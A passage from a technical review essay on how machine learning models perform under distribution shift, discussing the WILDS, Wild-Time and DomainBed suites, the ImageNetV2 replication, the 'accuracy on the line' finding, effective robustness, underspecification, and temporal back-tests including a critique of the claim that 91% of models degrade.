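The expression in the first pair of brackets is the performance lost by training on P instead of Q, which is the harm done by shift. The rest is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of data. Separating the two requires f_Q, and therefore as much labelled data from Q as from P, which none of the ten datasets has. Where they can, Koh and colleagues instead replace part of the training data with data from Q, train a model on the mixture and test it on the rest of Q. This tends to understate the harm, because the model has to fit both distributions at once. For the camera traps and code repositories, they use the score on the training domains, because the test cameras and repositories were chosen at random and the two sets should be about equally hard.

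The 93.2% accuracy for tumours was also measured on the training hospitals, and in this case the hospitals' slides may well differ in difficulty. Koh and colleagues therefore moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. So shift accounts for about 12 of the 23 points lost. The other 11 may reflect harder slides, or differences that the model could not learn from one extra slide.

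For one dataset considered for WILDS but left out, the drop in performance can be split into a part due to harder data and a part due to the shift. The task is to predict where a protein binds to DNA in a type of cell absent from training. For a protein called MAX, average precision was 68.3 on the training cell types and 45.0 on liver cells. A model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6, probably because the liver data are noisier. Harder data therefore account for about 10.7 of the 23.3 points lost, and the shift for about 12.6.

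Easier test data can hide the effect of a shift in the same way. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews from four product categories. It correctly classified 75.4% of new reviews in those categories and 75.2% of reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. A model trained on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery got 83.0% of them right, so the shift had lowered accuracy by almost eight points even though the first model's two scores were nearly equal.

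Another problem is that two rows of the table compare an average with a worst case. For the toxic comments, 92.2% is the accuracy over all comments. The 56.0% is the lowest true positive or true negative rate (the sensitivity and specificity of the earlier medical test) when both are calculated separately for comments mentioning each of eight groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. Suppose one comment in ten is toxic, and a model catches 60% of the toxic comments and passes 96% of the others, whichever group they mention. Its accuracy is 92.4% and its lowest rate is 60%, even though it performs equally well for every group. The actual classifier did treat groups differently, but by less than the 36-point gap suggests.

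The Amazon row compares the model's accuracy on the average reviewer with its accuracy on the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The test set has 75 reviews from each reviewer. If the model were equally accurate on all reviewers, chance would still put the 10th percentile at about 65%, which accounts for almost 7 of the 18 points. The rest reflects real differences between reviewers. These don't arise from the reviewers being new to the model, because Koh and colleagues found similar disparities whether or not the model had trained on other reviews by the same people.

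The size of a measured drop depends on the measure, even when both scores being compared use the same one. In new repositories, the code model lost 7.5 points on class and method names, which programmers most often want completed, but 4.9 points on all tokens (the words and symbols of the code), because brackets and keywords are the same everywhere.

### Shifts over the years

Land use is the only task in WILDS that tests a model on later years. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled a suite for this kind of shift alone, with six tasks from five datasets. For each task, they trained one model on the earlier years and another on all years, then tested both on the later years. Comparing the two controls for the difficulty of the later data, as the mixed comparison in WILDS does.

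| Task | Earlier years | Later years | Later years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in American school yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Category of a news story, from its headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
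| Subject of a research preprint, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

The average drop of 20% given in the abstract is too high even by the suite's own results. The six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting values. The comparison with training on all years confirms the effect of shift on five of the six tasks, not on every task as Yao and colleagues write. On hospital readmission, the model trained on all years did worse on the later years than the model trained only on the early ones, so the loss of almost 12 points is not evidence of harm from shift.

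Performance did not always decay steadily. Models trained on yearbook portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

The land use images in Wild-Time and WILDS come from the same collection, but accuracy dropped by 4 points in Wild-Time and 16 in WILDS. WILDS uses training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, and counts only the region with the lowest accuracy, whereas Wild-Time leaves no gap between the training and test years and averages over regions. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy hardly differed between regions until they also tested on later years, so the two changes together reduced accuracy more than either alone would suggest. How severe the shift is depends on whether one is interested in average accuracy or in accuracy for the worst region, which is often the one with the least data.

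### Training methods designed for shift

Standard training ignores the domain labels. Many researchers have tried to use them, usually hoping that patterns shared by several hospitals in the training data will also hold at a new one. Koh and colleagues tested three well-known methods of this kind.

CORAL adds a penalty to the training error when the means and covariances of a network's features differ between domains. The features are the numbers in the last layer, from which the network computes its answer. The penalty pushes the network to produce statistically similar features for slides from every hospital.

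Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best linear classifier differs from one domain to another. If a background appears with deer at one camera and with foxes at another, a feature that records the background needs a different classifier at each camera, so using that feature increases the penalty.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) has no such penalty. It minimizes the error on whichever training domain currently has the highest error.

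Standard training had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. On the camera traps, CORAL scored slightly higher than standard training, at 32.8 against 31.0, while IRM scored only 15.1. At the new hospital, standard training reached 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for Group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL. The classes are balanced at every hospital, so this result can't be due to label shift, which theory predicts can defeat methods that match features across domains.

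Toxicity was the exception, with Group DRO raising the worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM reached about 66%, though Koh and colleagues attribute this to training on more comments from minority groups, not to the penalties. This was the only dataset whose test groups all appeared in the training data, so Group DRO could give more weight to the groups on which the model did worst. It cannot do this for a hospital with no slides in the training data.

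Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had similarly found that carefully tuned standard training did as well as the best specialized methods on older image datasets, most of which involve less realistic shifts. They suspected that many published gains came from inconsistent experiments. Researchers used different networks and often did not report how they had chosen their settings, so they may have chosen them on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a suite called DomainBed and used it to run nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

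It also beat the best earlier published results on four common datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. This comparison is less informative than the one within DomainBed, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on two of the four datasets. But it suggests that a better network and more varied training images helped at least as much as the specialized algorithms had.

Their main recommendation was that every method should specify how to choose its settings without data from the test domain. They compared three ways to choose settings. The first picks the settings that do best on held-out data from the training domains. The second picks those that do best when each training domain in turn is left out of training and used for evaluation. The third, which they call an oracle, picks settings using data from the test domain. They include the oracle for study but do not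 accept it as a valid way to compare methods, because someone facing a new domain would have no such data.

On the tumour slides, this problem arises even with standard training and fixed settings. Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random numbers. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.4 points at the test hospital, about twice that at the hospital used for tuning. Some of the ten networks did well everywhere, but nothing in the training or tuning data reliably identified them. Koh and colleagues concluded that even a test at one outside hospital may not be enough.

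In Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues tested 13 approaches and found none that consistently beat standard training, although there were gains on individual tasks. For research preprints, training on one year at a time, in chronological order, raised accuracy on later years from 45.9% to 50.3%, because the most recent years then had the most influence on the model. The same procedure lowered accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

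*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers one explanation for these failures. CORAL and IRM use penalties meant to narrow the gap between the error on the training domains and the error in a new one. The paper's hypothesis is that these penalties also raise the training error, and so can make a model worse in both places. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as the training error stays at an optimum, and its experiments supported the hypothesis. The code completion results in WILDS fit this explanation. CORAL shrank the gap between old and new repositories from 7.5 points to 4.7, but accuracy fell on both, from 75.4% to 70.6% on the old ones and by two points on the new ones. A small gap is therefore a bad goal in itself, since a model that guesses at random has no gap.

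Methods aimed at a known difference have done better. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on a variant of the tumour data, in which researchers closed the performance gap between hospitals by randomly altering the colours of the training slides. They could choose this method because they knew that staining was the main difference. CORAL and IRM have to infer the differences from the training domains alone, and the tumour data include only three such domains. These results don't establish how models pretrained on web-scale data would perform.

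### Pictures and tables

The suites described so far consist mostly of images and text, while banks, hospitals and public agencies often work with tables. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) built the TableShift suite for such data, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and health care. Models lost more accuracy on tasks where the proportions of yes and no answers had changed more. Robust training methods could narrow the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but again lowered in-distribution accuracy.

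Liu, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2023) built a suite called WhyShift and asked which kind of shift caused the performance losses. In tests of 86,000 combinations of models and settings on five tabular datasets, concept shift was the most common kind.

Image suites are markedly different. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of their seven datasets, the domain changes the pictures but probably not the correct answer for any given picture. The difference may come from what the input leaves out. A picture of a dog usually contains everything needed to recognize the dog, but a row in a table records only a few facts about a person. The many omitted facts can differ between places and years, so people with identical rows can have different outcomes. The DNA data mentioned above are like a table in this respect. The same stretch of DNA binds a protein in one type of cell and not in another, partly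 because of other proteins that are not in the input.

If concept shift is common in tabular data, it would explain why general-purpose methods fail there, and collecting new labels or adding columns would address the problem more directly.

### What the suites left out

Models show a large performance drop on all ten WILDS datasets and on nearly all Wild-Time tasks because such a drop was a criterion for inclusion. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe several realistic shifts that they tested and excluded.

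Time made little difference to product reviews. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was right about 76.0% of reviews from 2014 to 2018. Training on reviews from the later years instead improved accuracy by at most 1.1 points in any year. For the review site Yelp, the same comparison gave a difference of at most about 3 points. A change of product category on Amazon did harm in a few cases, such as clothing, but little or none in most. (Some of the comparison models had fewer reviews to learn from, so a few of these losses may be larger than they look.)

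Yelp reviewers showed an accuracy gap similar to the one that put Amazon reviewers into the suite, but more of it was due to chance. Average accuracy for new Yelp reviewers was 71.5%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56.0%, a gap of 15.5 points compared with Amazon's 18.1. Each Yelp reviewer contributed only 25 reviews to the test, and Koh and colleagues calculated that chance alone would lower the 10th percentile to 60.1%. That leaves about 4 points of real variation, compared with about 11 for Amazon.

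The same change in the data can reduce performance on one task but not on another. For BDD100K, a collection of images from car cameras, the task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and pedestrians, were present. A model trained on roughly equal numbers of day and night images became more accurate when tested only on images taken outside daylight hours, rising from 87.1% to 89.7%. The accuracy of a model trained on images from New York fell by one point on images from California. Other researchers had found that such changes reduce performance on the same images when the task is to draw a box around each object or trace its outline. Koh and colleagues remark that at night it is easier to recognize tail lights than to mark exactly where the car begins and ends.

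The data on police stops in New York show a large racial disparity in model performance that is not caused by shift. The task was to predict which pedestrians stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians flagged by the model had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. A shortage of suitable training data does not appear to be the cause, because a model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them (13.1%), and Black and Hispanic people made up over 90% of those stopped. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are less informative for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

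On the DNA data, by contrast, models did perform worse under shift. The data were still unsuitable because training was unstable, cell types differed widely in difficulty, and no single model could fit all the cell types at once.

Yao and colleagues also selected datasets for a drop in performance, but they required the drop to be gradual. They rejected a weather dataset because a model trained on earlier months classified rainfall in later months almost as well as a model trained on all months (46.1% accuracy versus 47.6%). They rejected a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to their targets because performance dropped suddenly, in 2017. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72 after training on all years and 0.36 after training on only the earlier ones, a larger proportional loss than any in the suite.

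Selection thus removed severe shifts along with mild ones. Koh and colleagues note that many shifts in medicine are concept shifts, caused by new procedures or new definitions of a disease, and that it is hard to build a benchmark in which a model could learn to cope with them. They also excluded every case in which the model influences its own future data, such as fraud detection and recommendation. Within the tumour data, however, they chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most different. Accuracy at the hospital used for tuning was 84.9%, so testing there would have shown a loss of 8 points instead of 23, although tuning on a hospital's slides inflates the score there.

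Because of this selection, a suite cannot be used to estimate how often shift does harm. If 20 of every 100 real shifts lowered a model's score by 15 points and the other 80 lowered it by one point, the average loss would be 3.8 points. If 90 lowered it by 15 points and the other 10 by one point, the average would be 13.6. Researchers who kept only datasets with large drops would publish the same suite in both cases, with an average loss of 15 points. The suite would correctly describe the severity of the shifts in it, so a developer who expects a similar shift could learn how bad the loss might get, but not whether such large losses are rare or common.

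Counting the datasets that WILDS rejected does not show how often shift causes large drops in performance. The candidates came largely from fields whose specialists were already struggling with shift, and nobody recorded the datasets that were never considered. Estimating that frequency requires a sample of models or datasets that someone chose before knowing how large the drops would be.

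## Comparisons of many models on old and new test sets

Developers usually choose the model with the highest accuracy on an ordinary held-out test set. After a shift, that choice is still sound only if the same model also does best on the new data. To check this, researchers have scored large numbers of models, sometimes more than a thousand, on both their usual test set and a new one, and plotted the two scores against each other.

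### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used to compare image classifiers since 2009, usually in a version with 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate pictures from the same site, Flickr, and from about the same years. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a given category. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. Some of the 48 were old test images, so Recht and colleagues could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each category they picked ten new images whose selection frequencies had a similar spread to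 those of the old images, 10,000 in all.

Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 and 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 and 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 and 21 |
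| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 and 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 and 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 and 65 |

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder. Chance cannot explain it, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point at most. Overuse of the old test set was a more plausible cause, since researchers had been adjusting their models to the same images for almost a decade, which can inflate scores. If overuse were responsible, the newest models, which had benefited from the most adjustment, should have lost the most. But models with higher scores on the old test lost less, as each additional point there went with 1.11 points on the new one. The figure was 1.69 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories for which Recht and colleagues also built a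 new test set. They acknowledge that overuse might still have inflated every model's old score by the same amount.

### How much of the drop came from selecting the images

Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same candidate images. On the first, which included only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. On the second, which used the ten most frequently selected images in each category, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. This difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding the 2012 network AlexNet and a few models tuned to match it.

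Matching selection frequencies should have removed this effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that it did not, because a selection frequency based on about ten workers per image is only an estimate. Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of selecting a clear image and a 60% chance of selecting an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of the old test images are clear, since ImageNet's makers had already filtered them, but only 20% of the new candidates are. Among images that exactly eight of ten workers selected, Bayes' rule gives 87% clear for the old ones but only 29% for the new ones. Matching on the estimates therefore makes the new test set harder than the old one.

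Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new ones had averaged slightly higher in the original experiment. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The slope fell to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the better models' extra gains may also have come from the selection.

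Images that hurried workers select less often are not necessarily harder for a careful person. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five of the paper's authors trained to recognize the 1,000 categories. They then labelled 1,000 images from each test set, and any category that appeared in the picture counted as correct. Each person's accuracy differed by less than one point between the two sets, while models lost 5 to 8 points, so whatever makes the new images harder affects models much more than trained people. The best person went from 97.3% to 96.5%, and the widely used network ResNet-50 went from 84.2% to 75.7%.

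Ordinary scoring accepts only one answer per image, but a photograph of a desk often shows a screen and a keyboard as well. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label for 48% of the new images but only 16% of the old. Across 315 models, accepting any valid label reduced the drop in accuracy from between 6 and 14 points to between 0 and 11, and 78 models lost less than one point. However, different teams labelled the two sets, and if the team that labelled the new images accepted labels more readily, it made the new test easier. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues that 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new have more than one valid label. On those figures, extra labels would explain much less of the drop.

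The drop of 5 to 8 points is more trustworthy because the same people judged both sets. It does not include Engstrom and colleagues' correction, and adding that might shrink the drop further. It also does not measure the harm from shift alone, which would require a model trained on many images of the new kind. Recht and colleagues trained on part of the new test set and found that this did not explain the drop, but the whole set is less than 1% of the size of ImageNet.

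None of these corrections overturns the ranking, but *Are we done with ImageNet?* gives a different reason for caution about it. The paper collected new labels for the old images and found that the gains of recent models were substantially smaller on these than on the original labels. Recht and colleagues had copied the original labelling procedure, so a model that had learned the quirks of that procedure would have kept its advantage on their new test set.

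### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted new accuracy against old, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. They offer a simple model of how this could happen. Give each classifier j a skill sⱼ and each image a difficulty τ, and let the classifier be right with probability Φ(sⱼ − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

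Φ((sⱼ − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

The inverse of Φ, known as the probit transform, turns the accuracy on each test set into a linear function of skill, so plotting one transformed accuracy against the other gives a straight line. If the new images are harder but equally varied, every classifier's transformed accuracy falls by the same amount. A fall of 0.35, for instance, lowers an accuracy of 80% to 69% and one of 95% to 90%. The better classifier loses fewer percentage points only because it started higher. The derivation assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, and Recht and colleagues present it as an illustration, not as the true cause.

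*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examines how far the pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, after the probit transform.

| Training data | New test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
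| Satellite images from WILDS | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated images of objects | Changed lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photos from WILDS, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photos from WILDS only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. Models trained on a random 1% of the images, or stopped early, were lower on that line. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not predict this, because it can guarantee that performance on new data is predictable only when it is close to performance on old data. Here it was predictable but much lower.

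An ordinary test can show which model will do better after such a shift, but not how well it will do. The line relating old accuracy to new accuracy is different for ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10's new test set, and finding either line requires labelled data from the new setting. Even the ranking is less certain than an R² of 0.996 suggests, particularly among models of similar accuracy, which are the ones developers mostly choose between. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from about 21% to 83% accuracy on the old test, and a line can fit such a range very well even if models with close scores change places, as the first and fourth did.

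### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on new data may only mean that a model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. If β(a) is the accuracy on new data that the line predicts for a model with accuracy a on the old data, the effective robustness of a model f is

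ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f)).

On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' line is roughly β(a) = 1.11a − 20.2, in percentage points. A model with 80% accuracy on the old test should get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A second model that gets 83% on the old test and 73% on the new one is more accurate on the new images, but its effective robustness is only 1.1 points because the line predicts 71.9%.

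Effective robustness alone is a poor goal. A model on the line with 80% accuracy on the old test and 68.6% on the new would fall to about 40% and 34% if half its answers were replaced with random guesses. The line predicts 24% on the new test for a model that gets 40% on the old, so the model's effective robustness would rise from zero to 10 points while its accuracy halved. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on new data that a method causes. They found a real example in video frames, where models trained to withstand deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For networks of the ResNet-50 type, however, this training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points.

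Across 204 ImageNet models, methods designed for robustness gave little or no benefit on new photographs. Models that withstood artificial noise and blur were only slightly more likely to do better on ImageNetV2 than their accuracy on the original test set predicted (a correlation of 0.24), and resistance to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with this (−0.05). Only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

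### Where the relation is weak or reversed

For one test set in Taori and colleagues' study, ImageNet-A, the line relating models' accuracy to their accuracy on ImageNet was bent. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A test built from one model's mistakes can therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between that model and its successors.

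Miller and colleagues found that when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the strength of the relation between models' accuracy on the original and noisy images depended on the kind of noise. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. This agrees with their theoretical analysis, in which a linear relation appears when a shift keeps the shape of the data's covariance and can disappear when that shape changes. But they could not say in general which real shifts would produce a linear relation.

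Models that do better on the old test set can also do worse on the new one. Suppose that the background of a photograph identifies the animal 95% of the time in the old data and 50% of the time in the new, while the animal's shape identifies it 90% of the time in both. A model that relies on shape gets 90% on both tests, and one that relies on the background gets 95% on the old test and 50% on the new. Among models that use the background for some photographs and shape for the rest, accuracy on the new test falls by eight percentage points for every point gained on the old one.

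In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation between models' accuracy on the old and new test sets negative. Choosing the model with the best score on the old test set would then be worse than choosing at random. To fit a wrong label, a model has to memorize something irrelevant about that case, which can cause errors when the irrelevant features change. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the error on new data and characterize the noise and irrelevant features that make it large.

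### Equal on the usual test, different after a shift

If background and shape had each identified the animal 90% of the time in the old data, a model that relied on background and one that relied on shape would have scored the same on the ordinary test. Something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training might have determined which model resulted. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. The training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally accurate models a developer gets, and those models may behave differently in use.

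Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of network on the tumour slides in WILDS and found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new hospital. The differences remained after they averaged each kind of network over ten training runs, so random variation between runs was not the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between accuracy at the training hospitals and at the new one. Strongly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

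Some of this spread may arise because the test patches come from only ten slides per hospital. A model that handles the staining of one slide badly misclassifies hundreds or thousands of similar patches. When Miller and colleagues filled a CIFAR-10 test set with near-copies of a few images, accuracy after the shift varied far more from model to model. A test with many more slides from a new hospital might therefore show smaller differences.

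The results across WILDS as a whole are less alarming. Koh and colleagues trained the same network several times on each dataset, and the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points out-of-distribution and 2.0 in-distribution. Retraining usually changed the score on new data only slightly more than the score on old data. This does not contradict the results on tumour slides. The average combines the slides, where the standard deviation was 6.4 points, with datasets that varied little. Koh and colleagues' runs also differed only in their random numbers, whereas Miller and colleagues compared many kinds of network. Underspecification is thus a serious problem on some datasets and a minor one on others, and developers cannot tell from the ordinary test score which kind they have.

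### Models pretrained on very broad data

All the models on a line were trained on the same limited dataset, so a model trained on much broader data might not fall on it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on images and their captions from the web. It can sort pictures into categories described in words without training on labelled examples of them, which researchers call zero-shot use. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models on many shifts and lay well above the ImageNet line.

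The amount of data does not explain this. The same paper attributes CLIP's robustness to its training data, but notes that randomly discarding part of a training set changes accuracy and not effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had similarly found that a network trained on 300 million images lay 0.23 points below the ImageNetV2 line, while another that used the same collection in a different way lay 1.1 points above it.

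Broad pretraining moves models off the line on some tasks but not others. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on new tasks. On satellite images, the networks became more accurate on both tests but stayed on the line. On camera-trap photos, they followed a different line from networks trained only on those photos. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with new cameras but not with pictures all taken from directly above.

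A model may be above the line because it learned something that holds across settings, or because its training data included pictures like those in the new test. If a model was trained on thousands of sketches, its accuracy on a test of sketches is little evidence of how it would handle a kind of image that was not in its training data. In Miller and colleagues' theoretical analysis, pretraining data that contain information about the shift can lift a model above the line, which allows for the second cause.

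The line describes models trained on the old distribution, which gives them an advantage on the old test set. To see what happens without this advantage, Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 with no further training. These models' scores on the old and rebuilt test sets were closer together than those of models trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on the rebuilt set. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from losing the advantage, and part probably comes from harder images. In the same comparison, CLIP lay only slightly above the line. A model without the advantage can have high effective robustness and still be the worse choice. For example, a model with 70% accuracy on the old ImageNet test set and 65% on ImageNetV2 would lie 7.5 points above the line, but it would be less accurate on the new images than an ordinary model with 80% and 68.6%.

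Anzaku and colleagues' more recent comparison suggests that methods other than training on broad data can also reduce the drop on ImageNetV2. EVA and BEiT v2, which learned partly by imitating CLIP, lost less than one point when any valid label counted as correct. But so did several versions of VOLO, a network trained on ImageNet alone with extra labels for the parts of each picture. The doubt about the two sets of labels applies to this result too.

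The measurements of CLIP date from 2021 and 2022 and concern image classification, so they give no estimate for the general-purpose models of 2026. Such results have since become harder to interpret, because models now learn from more of the web and it is harder to find a test that differs from their training data. Material created after the training data were collected is one of the few kinds certain to be new.

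## Tests of models on data newer than their training data

A deployed model always runs on data newer than its training data, and developers can simulate this with stored records. In a back-test, they pick a past date, train a model only on records from before it, and test the model on records from after it. The method is common in finance, and Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) adapted it to medicine in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*. They train a model on the data that would have been available on a simulated deployment date and test it on each later year or month in the dataset. They then repeat this with later deployment dates.

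A random split hides decay because it puts cases from every year into the training set. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, give an example from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. Its database stored heart rate under code 211 until 2008, when a new record system began to store it under code 220045. A model trained on a random split can learn both codes, but a model put into use in 2007 could have learned only the first. On most of Zhou and colleagues' datasets, a model trained on random cases from all years beat every model trained only on data available at the time.

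Medical researchers still rarely run back-tests. Zhou and colleagues checked the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that none took time into account. One reason is privacy. The public version of the Boston records shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, to between 2100 and 2200, so researchers can't put the patients in chronological order.

A back-test can measure decay as the drop in the old model's score on later data, or as the gap between its score and that of a model trained on more recent data. As with the benchmark suites, only the second measure accounts for the possibility that later cases are harder.

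The choice of measure matters in practice. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) applied both measures to 1,010 prediction tasks, comparing consecutive years. The first measure flagged 72 tasks and the second flagged 98, but only 37 tasks were flagged by both. In predicting abnormally slow blood clotting, the 2017 model scored lower in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did no better, so retraining would have gained nothing. In predicting who would have a colonoscopy, the 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but it was still outdated, because a model trained on 2020 data scored much higher.

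### The claim that 91% of models degrade

The claim that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The study combined four standard kinds of model (a penalized linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network) with 32 datasets. Two cover the next day's weather in Basel, four cover waiting times at outpatient clinics, 15 cover flight delays at American airports and 11 cover the next day's closing price of a stock.

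For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picks a random date, trains the model on the year before it, and tests the model again after a random interval, which can be as long as half the period the dataset covers. The result is the relative error,

E_rel = (mean squared error after the interval) / (mean squared error at the time of training),

so a value of 1 means no decay. Vela and colleagues plotted these values against the model's age, with curves for the median and the two quartiles, and reported degradation in 91% of pairs, which is 116 or 117 of them.

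They do not say what counted as degradation. In their discussion they call a model accurate as long as E_rel is below 2, but they apply this threshold only to two sample datasets. The difference between a strict and a lax criterion is large. Their models initially explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome (an R² of 0.7 to 0.9). If a model starts at an R² of 0.8 and the variation in the outcome stays the same, a 10% rise in error lowers R² to 0.78, which few users would notice, while a doubling of error lowers it to 0.60.

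The 128 pairs are also not 128 separate pieces of evidence. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, one snowstorm or market fall affects many of them at once, and the four models for each dataset all see the same data. None of the models was a live system. Zhou and colleagues point out that people in finance update such models constantly, so a stock model left alone for a year or more is not typical. The relative error compares the old model's error with its own earlier error, not with that of a newly trained model, so harder test periods can raise it. On the other hand, Vela and colleagues made decay look milder by leaving out every dataset with an abrupt change in the outcome, since abrupt changes do some of the worst damage.

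The individual curves are more informative than the percentage. Some models hardly changed for several years, including one for patient waiting times, although that dataset had outliers and a downward trend. On the weather data, the linear regression stayed accurate, while a neural network using the same training and test data worked well for about a year and then failed badly. In other cases the median error stayed low but the gap between the quartiles widened, so any single deployment became less reliable. Some errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger cycle, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year.

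A fixed model's expected error is an average over the joint distribution of inputs and answers, so it can change only if that distribution changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can trigger but does not fully explain. They had checked that the outcome showed no abrupt change, but a distribution can shift a great deal without one. If a stock climbs steadily for two years, for example, its chart looks unremarkable. A random forest predicts averages of the prices in its training data, so it can never predict a price above the highest of them, whereas a linear model can follow the climb. The curves are good evidence for the narrower claim that the same gradual shift can ruin one model and leave another unharmed, and that a chart of the outcome may give no warning of it.

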